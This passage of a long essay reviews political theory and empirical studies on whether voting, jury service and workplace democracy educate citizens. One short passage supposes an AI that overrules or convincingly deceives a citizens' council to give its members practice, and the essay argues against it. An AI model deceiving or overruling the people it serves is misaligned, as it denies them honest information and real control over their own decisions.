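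Schumpeter also doubted that people always learn from responsibility. People suffered for generations from poor hygiene without connecting their illnesses to their habits, and until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did almost nothing to isolate patients with smallpox or measles. Both groups had a stake in preventing disease. People learn from consequences only when they can trace them to a decision, which is easy with a blocked drain but hard with a pension reform that takes thirty years to show its effects. Schumpeter also noticed slack thinking in parliaments and even in councils of war, whose members have real power but share it with a dozen others.

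### The five-nation survey

By the 1950s social scientists could study citizens' attitudes with large surveys. In *The Civic Culture*, Almond and Verba (1963) tried to find out which habits of mind help a democracy last, since democracy had survived the 1930s in Britain and the United States but not in Germany. They interviewed more than 5,000 people in those three countries and in Italy and Mexico. According to the archived record of the data, ICPSR's *Civic Culture Study, 1959-1960* (1984), the researchers chose adults by random sampling in several stages and interviewed them in person.

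Many of the questions concerned political efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand and influence politics. Interviewers asked people, for example, what they could do if the government were considering a regulation they thought unjust. Britons and Americans felt more capable of doing something than Germans, Italians and Mexicans did. People who recalled having a say at home, at school or at work tended to feel more capable in politics. Almond and Verba thought work probably mattered most, because a boss is the authority most adults deal with every day.

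Their ideal was a mixture, not more participation by everyone. Most people would leave politics alone most of the time but believe they could step in, and politicians would behave better because they believed it too. On this view, citizens' confidence can benefit a country even if they rarely act on it.

The survey could not show whether having a say makes people confident, because the researchers interviewed each person only once and could not see which came first. People who are already confident may speak up more both at work and in politics. Educated people may get both the jobs in which managers consult them and the knowledge to follow the news. Memory could also produce the pattern, if people who feel powerful at forty are more likely to remember that their parents listened to them at fourteen. Comparing the countries does not solve the problem, because there were only five, and they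 differed in wealth, schooling and recent history as well as in habits of participation.

Political efficacy also differs from civic capacity. A man may feel sure that he understands the budget and be wrong. If serving on a works committee made people more confident without improving their judgment, it would still look like a success in a survey of efficacy.

### Pateman on factories and politics

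In *Participation and Democratic Theory*, Pateman (1970) argued that Schumpeter and the political scientists who followed him had misread earlier writers and ignored much of the sociological evidence. In her view, Schumpeter's "classical doctrine" was a myth because it lumped together people who had wanted participation for different reasons. Jeremy Bentham and James Mill wanted people to vote so that they could protect their interests. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, John Stuart Mill and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole also wanted participation to change the people who took part, and Pateman built her theory on these three.

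Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) imagines a small society in which the citizens assemble to vote on laws that bind them all equally. A citizen who wants to impose a burden on others has to bear it himself, so he learns to consider their interests along with his own. In Pateman's reading, people who make the rules they live under also remain their own masters and come to feel that they belong to the community. She thought such a system could sustain itself because it produces the kind of citizens it needs. Rousseau's citizens, however, were roughly equal in property and few enough to meet. He also preferred that they not confer before voting, so they learn much more from sharing the consequences of a law than from debating it.

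Pateman took from Mill the idea that people learn public business by doing it locally, and his hope that workers' cooperatives would train their members' intelligence and their sympathy for one another. Cole, writing around the end of the First World War, focused on industry. He thought people who spend their working lives taking orders will be servile in politics, whatever their formal rights. He therefore wanted workers to elect their foremen, and guilds of workers to run whole industries.

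Pateman herself claims that people who share in decisions at work gain skills and political efficacy, the belief that they can influence politics, and that these make them more active in politics. Later writers call this the spillover thesis. It partly explains Schumpeter's lawyer, who is skilled but whose work gives him no reason to think he can change a national policy. A worker who has helped to change how her factory runs may expect to influence the council too. But her confidence doesn't give her vote more weight, so it helps only if she also finds some public business in which a few determined people can make a difference.

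Partly for this reason, Pateman treated a firm as a political system in its own right. A factory has rulers, rules and penalties, and the decisions made there shape its workers' lives. If she was right, workers who run a factory are already practising self-government, even if they never attend a political meeting. Her case then depends less on spillover, but her readers have to accept a broader idea of politics.

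She was strict about what counted as participation. She used the term pseudo-participation for discussions that a supervisor holds to win workers over to a plan management has already chosen. In partial participation, workers can influence a decision but management has the final say. In full participation, every member has equal power over the outcome. She also distinguished daily shop-floor decisions from those about investment and strategy. Workers might have full power over one kind and none over the other.

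She drew on the surveys of efficacy and on studies of firms that gave workers more control over their jobs. The workplace studies suggested that workers liked this control and could use it without ruining the business. She also examined Yugoslavia, where workers elected councils with formal authority over their enterprises. Managers and skilled men often dominated these councils, but she concluded that the country's experience gave no good reason to think industrial democracy impossible.

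The Yugoslav evidence is relevant to whether workers can run factories, but it could not show whether doing so makes them better citizens of a democracy, because Yugoslavia was a one-party state. Elden (1981), in *Political Efficacy at Work*, points out that the rest of Pateman's evidence was indirect. None of the extensive research on industrial organisation measured the political effects of workplace democracy. Later studies did, and *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* (2022) describes their results as inconsistent.

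### Macpherson's circle

In *The Life and Times of Liberal Democracy* (1977), the Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson considered how a self-sustaining system like Pateman's could begin. He thought that a participatory democracy would need people to stop seeing themselves mainly as consumers, and would need much less economic inequality than existed. But he doubted that either change could happen without much more participation, so participation seemed to require the kind of citizens it was supposed to create.

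Macpherson looked for weak points in the circle. People were beginning to weigh the harms of economic growth, such as pollution, and some were learning from neighbourhood campaigns and disputes at work that apathy left them worse off. He also thought they might come to doubt that capitalism could go on meeting their expectations as consumers. None of these developments required citizens to change first. He hoped they would lead to a pyramid system, with face-to-face democracy at the bottom and elected delegates at each level above. In a critical essay, Kenneth Minogue calls this a "water colour sketch of social democracy" and says it is hard to foresee how it would work.

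The circle is a feedback loop and doesn't make participatory democracy impossible. People need some capacity to take part, and they gain more by doing so. A tenants' group that starts by dealing with a broken lift may be fit to discuss the rent a year later. The loop can also run in reverse. If a meeting goes badly because nobody knows how to chair it, fewer people come to the next one, and those who might have learned to chair never do. A community could therefore settle into either an active or a passive pattern, and a small push might not be enough to shift it. If so, civic capacity lost through lack of practice could be much harder to regain than it would have been to keep, which strengthens the recovery argument.

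### Barber and political talk

The American political theorist Benjamin Barber made a more ambitious case in *Strong Democracy* (1984). He contrasted "thin" democracy, in which people vote for representatives and otherwise look after their private interests, with "strong" democracy, in which citizens govern themselves at least some of the time. He compared voting to using a public toilet, because people queue together, do something in private and then go home.

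Barber agreed with Schumpeter that political questions have no independently correct answers, but concluded that citizens therefore have to create a common good by talking, listening and deciding together, which also changes what they want. If he is right, even a good despot's decisions would lack something, because part of what makes a public decision good is that the public made it. His argument is less convincing where some answers are plainly better than others. For example, if a town votes to keep a contaminated well open, the water remains unsafe however thoroughly residents discussed the decision.

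Barber wanted to give people power before educating them. He thought that people with real power soon see why they need knowledge, while people taught without being given responsibility stay indifferent to it. Schumpeter had made this point about lectures and discussion groups, and Barber turned it into a programme. He proposed neighbourhood assemblies, referendums in which voters could give more than a yes or a no, and a period of citizen service for everyone. The assemblies would begin by discussing local matters and gain the power to legislate later. By Barber's own reasoning, they would be unlikely to teach people much at first, unless people took part because they expected to gain that power.

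Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, described how public talk might make people more public-spirited. He was examining the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of rational discussion, but the same process would support Barber's argument. A man who wants a bypass because it will raise the value of his land can hardly say so at a public meeting, so he has to argue that it would be good for the town. If he keeps arguing this way for long enough, he may come to care about the town, because people find it hard to keep up a pretence forever.

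Elster had much sympathy with this idea but listed many ways it could fail. The landowner may sincerely persuade himself of an economic theory on which the bypass is the town's only hope. A unanimous vote may mean only that people followed the majority. Taking part in politics with others can also make people more selfish and less rational, and Elster recalled that witch hunts had sometimes begun in American towns, despite their reputation for freedom. Requiring a lot of discussion also favours privileged people, some of whom will turn up because they want power. Premise 2 of the educative argument therefore depends on how meetings are run, since a bad one could teach people to bully or to keep quiet.

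### The by-product objection

Elster's best-known objection to the participatory democrats appeared in *Sour Grapes* (1983) and again in his 1986 essay. It allows that participation may well improve people, but denies that this can be its main purpose. Some states, he argued, are essentially by-products, meaning that people can reach them only while aiming at something else. Sleep is a familiar example, because trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep a person awake. Applied to politics, the argument has five steps:

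1. Political work improves people because they take it seriously.
2. They take it seriously because they want some further result, such as a law or a verdict.
3. If they took part mainly to improve themselves, they would care much less about the result and would stop being serious about it.
4. The improvement would then disappear too, so it is essentially a by-product.
5. Someone who publicly defends an institution mainly by its educational effects invites people to take part for the sake of those effects, and so undermines them.

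Elster gave the example of a chess player who claims to play for elegance and not to win. He thought such a player was deceiving himself, because there is no elegant way to lose. He also cited the historian E. P. Thompson, who was asked by an interviewer whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect. Thompson replied that this was not really the point. He said the rally gave people self-respect, just as Chartism, the nineteenth-century campaign for working men's votes, had been good for the Chartists even though they never got their Charter. Elster answered that the Chartists would never have talked like that, and that they gained self-respect because they believed they might get the Charter and fought for it in earnest.

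Elster was right about the Chartists, but step 3 is too strong as a general rule. A woman may join a choir mainly to make friends and still care a lot about singing in tune, because she takes on the choir's standards when she joins. People who stand for a parish council to get out of the house can come to care just as much about the council's work, such as maintaining drains.

The objection does not apply to Mill either. Elster described a tradition from Mill to Pateman in which the goal of politics is to educate the participants, though he said his account was stylised. Mill also cared how well a government did the public's business, and Pateman wanted workers to control their working lives as well as learn from doing so. Neither told people to take part purely to improve their character. The objection does count against people who think, as Thompson did in that interview, that a political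 activity has succeeded if its participants feel better for it.

*On behalf of "the participation of the people"* notes that Joseph Chan and David Miller challenged Elster's critique in 1991, and that Miller has elsewhere defended democracy partly for its power to educate and partly for the status it gives participants. The argument from status is easier to defend in public than the argument from education, since a citizen who is told that she has a vote because she is everyone's equal has no reason to take voting less seriously.

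### Can the designer say why?

The people who set up an institution often have different reasons from the people who take part in it, but Step 5 assumes their reasons must be the same. A school may run a football league to keep its pupils fit, while the pupils play to win. Similarly, a legislature could keep juries because they educate jurors, while the jurors try to reach the right verdict.

Elster accepted part of this reply. Tocqueville could sensibly praise American institutions for their side effects, because he was a foreign observer assessing them after the fact. Elster wrote that the founders of a constitution may have the same effects in mind, but only secretly, since they cannot coherently give them as reasons in public debate.

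The football league still works when its purpose is known. The pupils know that the school wants them to get some exercise, and they still argue about offside. This matters because citizens in a democracy should be able to know why their institutions exist, so the reply would be a poor defence if it worked only while the designer kept quiet. Elster's later remarks are more cautious. In a footnote to *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, he repeats that nobody can publicly defend juries by their effect on jurors. In the next footnote he says only that jurors' motivation might suffer if they learned that the state preferred them to professional judges mainly for the sake of their characters. He cites no evidence for this prediction about jurors' behaviour.

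There is some reason to doubt the prediction. Suppose a juror in a robbery trial learns that the legislature keeps juries chiefly to educate people like her. She may find this patronising, but the defendant will still go to prison if she and the others convict him, and most people would find that reason enough to pay attention.

Now suppose she learns instead that a judge will quietly review the verdict and replace it if it is wrong. Her verdict then makes no difference, because the outcome is whatever the judge would have decided anyway. She could be on the winning side in ninety-nine trials out of a hundred without affecting any of them. Elster's objection does apply in this case, because the only reason left for her to make an effort is her own improvement.

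Participants can therefore know that the institution exists partly to educate them, as long as it still leaves the decision to them. The real-stakes condition follows from this, and it explains why an openly educational purpose arouses suspicion. A designer who cared only about teaching jurors, and who had a better judge of the facts available, would be tempted to let the jurors deliberate and then correct their verdict. Jurors who knew her reasons might suspect this, so to keep them serious she has to commit to accepting some verdicts she thinks are wrong.

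She would also need a reason that the defendant could accept for bearing the risk, for example that juries protect defendants from a biased judge, or that juries' mistakes are rare and no worse than a judge's.

### Participation as training

The real-stakes condition is too strict if it means that nobody can learn without power. Schumpeter's bridge players are alert although nothing beyond the game depends on how they play, and the Chartists learned from a campaign that did not achieve its aim. The Chartists believed they might succeed, and the bridge players have rules, quick results and someone to blame for each mistake. A good simulation could provide all of this and might train judgment quite well. It would be worse at teaching responsibility, because a player's mistakes would harm nobody outside the game.

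People also train seriously for decisions they expect to make later. Medical students practise on dummies because they expect to treat patients. Learner drivers pay attention even though the instructor has a second brake pedal, which the instructor hopes to use less each week. If an AI kept a council going only to give its members practice, and overruled them whenever it disagreed, they would never take charge of the decisions they were practising. They might learn procedure and some facts, but the conscientious ones would probably leave after a few years.

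If citizens learn from believing that they are deciding, an AI that convincingly deceived them would educate them as well as real power does. But the deception would also improve their judgment, and the better they became at noticing how decisions are made, the sooner some of them would discover it. Mill's despot who permitted free discussion faced much the same problem.

It would be more honest to let the council's decisions stand unless they would cause serious harm. Its members' choices would then have real but limited consequences, and someone would have to live with mistakes such as a badly placed bus stop or an underfunded library. People cannot get the educational benefit of deciding if a better ruler prevents all the consequences of deciding badly.

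### Mansbridge's verdict

By the end of the century, participatory democrats had a plausible account of how taking part might improve people and a much better idea of the conditions required, but still little direct evidence that it happened. The American political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who had earlier studied a Vermont town meeting and a crisis centre that its staff ran democratically, assessed the claim in *On the Idea That Participation Makes Better Citizens* (1999). She believed that taking part in democratic decisions makes many people better citizens, because this matched her own experience, but she said that neither she nor anyone else could yet prove it.

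Mansbridge thought that the changes were likely to be slow and subtle, and that the usual tools of social science were not sensitive enough to detect them. A sample-size calculation supports her. Suppose a year on a local council raised people's public spirit by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,570 new councillors and as many people who had not served, assigned to the two groups at random. No town has that many council seats, and towns do not fill them by lot. A small improvement could therefore be real and go unnoticed for decades. But the same difficulty would make the claim that participation educates people hard to disprove if it were false, and anyone who asks people to accept worse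 government for the sake of their education needs to know roughly how large the improvement is.

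## 1990s to 2026: whether voting educates voters

Mill thought voting taught voters a good deal, and the educative case for representative government depends on his being right. Researchers have used cash payments, changes in the law and the voting-age cutoff to measure what voting does to voters. The cutoff is useful because it assigns the vote almost at random among people born close to it. Someone who turns 18 on polling day may vote, while someone born a day later has to wait for the next election.

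### Why comparing voters with non-voters proves little

People who vote know more about politics than people who don't. Voting may teach them, or people who already follow politics may be more likely to vote. The second explanation is called self-selection, and it can be mistaken for an effect of voting. The philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to philosophy students, who mostly choose the degree because the subject already interests them.

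Voters do select themselves in this way. *Abolishing Compulsory Voting*, by Hooghe and Stiers, reports that when the Netherlands ended compulsory voting in 1971, turnout fell sharply, especially among young people, women and people with little interest in politics. The remaining voters were therefore more interested in politics, on average, than voters had been before, although voting had taught them nothing new.

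Researchers can adjust survey results for age, schooling and income, but not for things the survey didn't ask about, such as whether someone's family argued about the news at dinner. To get around this, they can study something that makes some people more likely to vote but is unrelated to their other traits. They can create this difference by paying randomly chosen people to vote, or use an existing one, such as whether someone's birthday falls just before or after the age cutoff for voting.

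### Paying people to vote

Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008), in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?*, offered money to 121 students at a Montreal college during the 2007 Quebec provincial election. To be paid, all of them had to complete two surveys, and half also had to vote. Having to vote made little or no difference to what the students knew or how engaged they were.

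The experiment was too small to settle much. With about 60 students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average student and one who scores higher than 69 per cent of the class. It could easily miss a much smaller difference.

A larger experiment had a different result. The political scientist Victoria Shineman surveyed 349 people before and after San Francisco's 2011 city election, and gave a random half of them a prepaid $25 card that would work only if they voted. The offer raised turnout from 45 per cent to over 80 per cent, she reported in *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information* (The Monkey Cage, 2012). In *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2016), she found that the people she had mobilised also became better informed.

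The type of election may explain the difference. San Francisco's was competitive and officially non-partisan, and voters ranked the candidates. Without party labels to go by, they needed to find out who the candidates were, whereas Quebec students could pick a party they had heard of since childhood.

The card changed the behavior of only about 35 in every 100 people, since the rest would have voted or stayed home regardless. If it affected knowledge only by getting people to vote, its effect on these extra voters equals the difference in knowledge between the two groups divided by the difference in turnout. For example, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups would mean an effect of 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.29 standard deviations, on the extra voters. However, it is a strong assumption that the card affected knowledge only through turnout. Someone with $25 at stake may read about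 the election because she feels she ought to earn the money.

These gains would matter more if the people who made them kept on voting. But Shineman (2013) found from voting records that the people she had mobilised were overall no more likely than the rest to vote in the 2012 general election. Turnout was higher only among those whom she had mobilised in a way that also made it easier for them to vote and find information later. Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, studied the records of millions of voters and found that people who had voted once because of chance circumstances did tend to vote again. The effect may not last when people vote because the law requires it. *Is compulsory voting habit-forming?* reports that turnout in Brazil rises among people newly obliged to vote, but that the increase fades as they get older. Even a lasting habit of voting is not civic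 capacity, since people can vote for the same party for decades without reading its manifesto.

### People born a few days apart

Leininger, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Coming of voting age*, surveyed 10,596 young Germans after three state elections. The voting age was 16 in Schleswig-Holstein (2017) and Brandenburg (2019), and 18 in Saxony (2019). Parents can't time a birth to suit an election sixteen years away, so people born just before the cut-off should differ from those born just after it only in the right to vote.

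Older teenagers may also talk more about politics than younger ones, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the vote from the effect of age. They fitted an equation of this form:

y = β₀ + τD + β₁(c − b) + β₂D(c − b) + error

Here y is a person's answer to a survey question, c is the cut-off date and b is the person's date of birth, so c − b is the number of days they were born before the cut-off. D is 1 if they could vote and 0 if they couldn't. The terms with β₁ and β₂ allow answers to change with age, at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, and τ measures any jump at the cut-off. The right to vote can cause such a jump, but age can't, because people born a day apart barely differ in maturity.

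The right to vote changed what people did. In the week before the election, those who could vote talked about politics with their families on 0.72 more days than those who could not, and with their friends on 0.47 more. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to use a voting advice application, an online tool that compares a user's opinions with the parties' positions. They felt better informed about the parties' programmes, but their knowledge was not tested.

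The researchers found no such jump in political interest, in the belief that voting is a duty, or in political efficacy. Interest rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect is unlikely to be more than about a fifth of a point. Leininger and colleagues had expected this, arguing that people form their basic attitudes to politics slowly, largely at home, but adapt their behaviour to the occasion. They also suspect that parents started some of the extra conversations because their child could now vote. This fits Mill's answer to the problem of the tiny vote, that voters learn because other people take the trouble to talk to them.

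Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, looked for longer-lasting effects. They used exact dates of birth in large surveys from Brazil and the United States to compare people just above and just below the ages at which voting becomes legal or compulsory. Turnout rose a lot, but political interest, membership of associations, social awareness and political knowledge did not, before the election or in the months and years after it. Holbein and Rangel describe these null effects as precisely estimated, meaning that the estimates were close to zero with small margins of error. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the Montreal result, where a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

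Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Voting Transformative?*, repeated the test with a very large survey of young Americans, then combined the results of all the studies that had isolated the effect of voting. People who had been induced to vote were no different from comparable people who had not been induced, whatever the inducement was. The average effect was near zero. Voters may still have learned from some elections, perhaps including San Francisco's, but such elections can't be typical.

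Brazil suits this kind of research because voting there is voluntary at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18. De Leon and Rizzi (2013) found that voting had no effect on young Brazilians' political knowledge or consumption of political information. Bruce and Costa Lima used a national survey of media habits and found that people who had just become obliged to vote were substantially more likely to watch the country's main television news. These findings conflict on whether young voters follow the news more, but people can watch the news without learning from it. In a Swedish study discussed by Leininger and colleagues, Rosenqvist found that pupils who turned 18 just in time for a national vote got no better grades in social studies than those who had to wait years for one.

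The gains that do appear tend to be in activities that take little effort. Keefer and Vlaicu (2025), in *Voting age, information experiments, and political engagement*, surveyed final-year pupils at thirty Mexican high schools a few weeks before a general election. According to their working paper, *Voting Eligibility and Political Engagement*, pupils just old enough to vote differed from those just too young in the most visible and least demanding forms of engagement. The young Germans' extra effort was also small, since using a voting advice application takes only a few minutes.

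### When Flanders stopped requiring people to vote

A change in Belgian law let researchers test whether voting maintains civic capacity as well as develops it. Belgium has required its citizens to vote since 1893, but Flanders dropped the requirement for local elections from 2024, while Wallonia and Brussels kept it. Dolan (2026), in *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds*, reports on a study of the change by Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh. They surveyed a panel of Belgians before and after the national and European elections in June 2024, when everyone still had to vote, and again before and after the local elections in October. The panel shrank from 6,067 people to 2,744 over the study.

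Between the local elections of 2018 and 2024, turnout fell from about 92 to 63 per cent in Flanders and from 87 to 84 per cent in the rest of Belgium. If turnout in Flanders would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as elsewhere, the new law accounts for 29 − 3 = 26 points of the fall. Stiers and Singh compared changes in political interest, knowledge, efficacy, trust and support for democracy in the same way, and found no significant differences. Even people who said they had stopped voting showed no measurable drop in interest or in support for democracy.

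The study covers only the first local election under the new rules. Anything Flemish adults had gained from years of compulsory voting was unlikely to disappear between June and October, and many of them had voted in June. Stiers calls the short time span the most important caveat. The knowledge test also had only four factual questions, so it could have missed a small decline.

### Voting on laws

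Voting on a proposed law might teach people more than voting for a representative, because they have to form a view on the question itself. Barber wanted more referendums partly for this reason. In *Educated by Initiative* (2004), Daniel Smith and Caroline Tolbert compared American states by how often citizens put laws on the ballot themselves. They found that people in states with more of these initiatives tended to vote more, know more about politics and feel more able to influence it.

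But initiatives are much more common in the western states, which differ from the rest of the country in many other ways. In 2015 Nicholas Seabrook, Joshua Dyck and Edward Lascher matched voters in states with initiatives to similar voters elsewhere, and found no relationship between initiatives and general political knowledge. They thought a long ballot might discourage learning by giving voters more choices than they can handle. Their result is evidence against the broad claim that direct democracy makes people better informed about government, but weaker evidence about whether people learn about the issue they are voting on. For example, a Californian could learn a lot about rent control during a campaign and still not know which party controls the Senate.

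### What the birthday studies can't detect

Mill asked a broader question than the birthday studies answer. A girl who misses the voting-age cut-off by a week hears the same campaign and sits through the same civics lessons as a girl who makes it, and she knows she will be able to vote next time. The good despot's subjects would never vote, and nobody would campaign for their support. Elections may educate a whole country by giving parties a reason to argue in public and newspapers a reason to report it. If they do, both girls benefit, and comparing them does not reveal that shared benefit.

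Some evidence hints at such a wider effect. Leininger and colleagues describe a trial in which some Norwegian municipalities let 16-year-olds vote. Political interest rose among the teenagers and also among young adults in the same places, who could already vote. In 2014, young Scots who could vote in the independence referendum were more interested in politics than English people of the same age. But Scotland was deciding whether to leave the United Kingdom, which would have been hard for them to ignore even if they couldn't vote.

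The surveys also mostly measured knowledge, interest and efficacy, so they showed little about responsibility or public spirit. And for first-time voters, they measured the effect of a single election, whereas Mansbridge had expected any change to be slow.

### What it costs to vote well

Schumpeter blamed voters' carelessness on their lack of responsibility for the result. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that this carelessness was also rational, since studying the issues takes time and will almost certainly not change who governs. This idea is now called rational ignorance.

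*Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?*, an unsigned manuscript on Ohio State University's philosophy website, sets this out as a formula:

expected value of voting = B × p − C

B is the benefit to the voter if the better candidate wins, p is the chance that her vote decides the election, and C is the value of what she gives up to vote. In a close US national election, p is about 1 in 10 million by the most optimistic estimates. The manuscript uses Brennan and Christopher Freiman's estimate that voting well takes at least 100 hours of preparation, which includes learning some economics, studying values and working on one's own biases.

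Suppose a voter values her time at $20 an hour and would be $1,000 better off under the better candidate. Preparing to vote well takes her 100 hours, which costs her $2,000. If her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit is a hundredth of a cent. For the benefit to match the cost, she would have to be $20 billion better off under the better candidate.

The result is very different if she cares about everyone else. If the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 330 million Americans, the total is $330 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $33,000. Studying is worth that much only if it takes her from certainly choosing the worse candidate to certainly choosing the better one. If it makes her ten percentage points more likely to choose correctly, it is worth $3,300, which is still more than it costs. If it makes her only five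 points more likely, it is worth $1,650, and she would do more good by spending her time on something else. In a state where one party always wins, her chance of deciding the election is so much lower that even perfect judgment might not justify 100 hours of study.

The philosopher Zach Barnett gives a general version of the case for voting. Suppose the better candidate would benefit the average person by at least twice what it costs one person to vote, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is greater than one divided by the number of voters. Voting's expected benefit to society is then greater than its cost. Barnett concedes that voting would rarely be rational for a wholly selfish person. According to the manuscript, his costs leave out the work of finding out which candidate is better.

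So a voter has a good reason to prepare only if she already cares a fair amount about strangers. This is awkward for the educative argument, because public spirit is one of the things voting is supposed to give her.

### Whether politics makes people worse

*Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* goes further and argues that voting trains people to be careless. It focuses on intellectual responsibility, the trait of reliably doing the thinking and inquiry a role requires because one recognises the duty to do so. On this account, a voter's duty is to vote only for a candidate she has good reason to believe would serve the common good at least as well as the others. People acquire intellectual traits like this through practice, and they tend to practise what their surroundings reward.

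The manuscript compares national elections to an online humanities course where nobody checks whether students use AI. Students who only want the credit have every reason to cheat, and by the end of the term cheating has become a habit. National elections similarly reward people for not thinking through their vote. Campaigns that urge everyone to vote, however little they know, make this worse because they give people a reason to vote but no reason to think about it first.

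The argument that elections don't reward careful thought is convincing, but the claim that they make carelessness a habit is much less so. Someone who votes without thinking in ten national elections over forty years has spent perhaps a few hours doing it. It is hard to see how such a rare act could build a vice or a virtue. The young Germans also put more effort into learning about politics when they could vote, although no single vote was likely to decide an election.

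Brennan makes a broader accusation in *Against Democracy* (2016). He sorts citizens into hobbits, who ignore politics, hooligans, who follow it the way fans follow a team, and vulcans, who weigh evidence calmly and are very rare. Mill hoped that participation would turn hobbits into something like vulcans. Brennan thinks it is more likely to turn them into hooligans, because politics gives people opponents to dislike and little reason to correct their own mistakes. Michael Hannon's work offers some support for this. He points out that better-informed citizens are often more partisan and better at picking out the facts that suit them. The San Franciscans in Shineman's study, though better informed, may therefore not have become better judges.

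But politics may simply attract hooligans. Brennan's self-selection objection to Mill applies equally to his own claim that politics corrupts people. If voting barely changes people, it doesn't corrupt them much. Brennan could fairly answer that the birthday studies mostly did not measure bias, and that years of campaigning and arguing might do harm that voting doesn't.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that pays no attention during a trial and convicts the defendant anyway. The defendant would have a right to reject the verdict even if it happened to be correct, because people with that kind of power over others must use it competently. Brennan thinks citizens have the same right against an ignorant electorate, and his argument doesn't depend on politics corrupting anyone. He therefore favours a moderate epistocracy, or rule by those who know more,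 in which people would have to show some competence to vote. He allows that this might still be unjust, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

One objection to this proposal is that the people it excluded would lose a chance to learn. The studies of voting make that objection weak, at least if those people lose only the vote, but do not bear on the objection from equality.

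### Voting as the weakest form of participation

The political theorist Colin Farrelly takes the opposite view from Brennan. In a passage the manuscript quotes, he writes that democratic culture "helps perpetuate and cultivate the habits of mind necessary for intellectual virtue". He has in mind citizens who inquire into public questions, discuss them and decide, and marking a ballot is only a small part of that. The manuscript criticizes him for giving only a broad outline of which virtues people gain and how. It also concedes that public debate and deliberation may teach responsibility better than voting does.

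Voting in a mass election lacks most of the things that might help a person learn. A voter decides alone, doesn't have to give reasons or hear objections, and seldom finds out whether she was right. The manuscript contrasts this with a village of 250 people who vote on how to share water and who keeps watch at night. If the village is evenly divided, a single vote has about a 1 in 20 chance of deciding the outcome. The villagers also learn most of what they need to know by living there.

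The results weaken premise 2 of the educative argument, that deciding public matters with real effect develops and maintains civic capacity, but only for voting in large elections. Defenders of the premise can reply that mass voting barely meets the real-stakes condition, so their theory predicts that it teaches little. This is a fair reply, but those who make it must give up Mill's claim that the vote itself educates a nation. Citizens who did nothing but vote every few years would lose very little education from the ballot itself if an AI replaced their representatives. They might still lose what they learn from election campaigns, and citizens who serve on juries or in assemblies might lose anything they learn there.

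## 1990s to 2026: whether juries, workplaces and assemblies educate their members

Unlike a voter in a mass election, a juror has to give reasons and listen to other people's, and she might well change the result. If taking part in government teaches people anything, the effect should appear in juries, staff meetings, village committees and citizens' assemblies.

### Jurors who started voting more

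Some trials collapse after the jury is seated, because the parties settle or the judge declares a mistrial. This usually has nothing to do with who the jurors are, so jurors from collapsed trials make a good comparison group for jurors who deliberated. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, used this comparison to test whether jury service makes people vote more. They copied the court records of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties, mostly from the late 1990s, and found voting records for 65 per cent of them. The typical voting record covered about five years before the trial and five years after. The team's 2010 book on juries uses the same data.

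Turnout rose only among people who had voted in fewer than half of elections before they sat on a criminal jury. If their jury reached a verdict, their later turnout was 4.3 percentage points higher than that of similar people whose trial collapsed. If the jury deadlocked on at least one charge, the gain was 6.8 points. Each extra charge the jury had to consider added a little over one point. Turnout didn't change among frequent voters or people who sat on civil juries.

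A gain of 4.3 points means one extra ballot per juror for every 23 elections. The evidence for even this gain is a bit thin, because the result for verdicts passed only a loose statistical test, which accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false positive instead of the usual one in twenty. But the researchers had predicted which group would change, and they found similar gains elsewhere: 7.7 points in their 2002 pilot, with 794 jurors, and 4.4 points in a separate sample from the Seattle area. The researchers also left out everyone who had never voted before serving, so the figures don't cover the people with the most room to improve.

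Tocqueville thought jurors learned partly by listening to the judge. Alternates, the spare jurors who sit through a trial in case somebody falls ill, hear everything the judge tells the jury but take no part in its discussion, so they should gain too if listening is enough. Their estimated gain was 2.2 points, about half that of jurors who reached a verdict. The standard error was about 4, so the alternates may have gained nothing, or as much as the jurors who reached a verdict. These results don't quite support Gastil's view, in the University of Washington's *Another Reason to Embrace Jury Duty* (2011), that deliberation was the key and nothing else mattered.

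The deadlocked juries are better evidence that people learn from discussion. They deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached a complete verdict, and their members gained at least as much despite failing to agree on one or more charges. But these jurors had presumably expected to decide the whole case, and some may have decided part of it, so their gains also fit the idea that people learn from believing that they are deciding.

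### Why civil juries disappoint

Tocqueville gave civil juries most of the credit for Americans' good sense, but civil juries are the ones that showed no effect. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014) suggest several reasons in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*. Many civil cases are about car accidents. Jurors can haggle over a sum of money instead of arguing until they agree. Judges can also set aside a civil verdict, and they regularly adjust the damages. This last reason resembles the case of the juror who learns that a judge will correct her mistakes, and it would fit the real-stakes condition.

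Hans and colleagues then re-examined the records of 3,378 civil jurors to see whether some kinds of civil jury raised turnout more than others. Turnout rose 3.8 points more among jurors who had judged a company or other organisation than among those who had judged only individuals. It rose 5.2 points more where the law required a unanimous verdict. They had predicted this second result, reasoning that jurors who need everyone's agreement have to argue more thoroughly.

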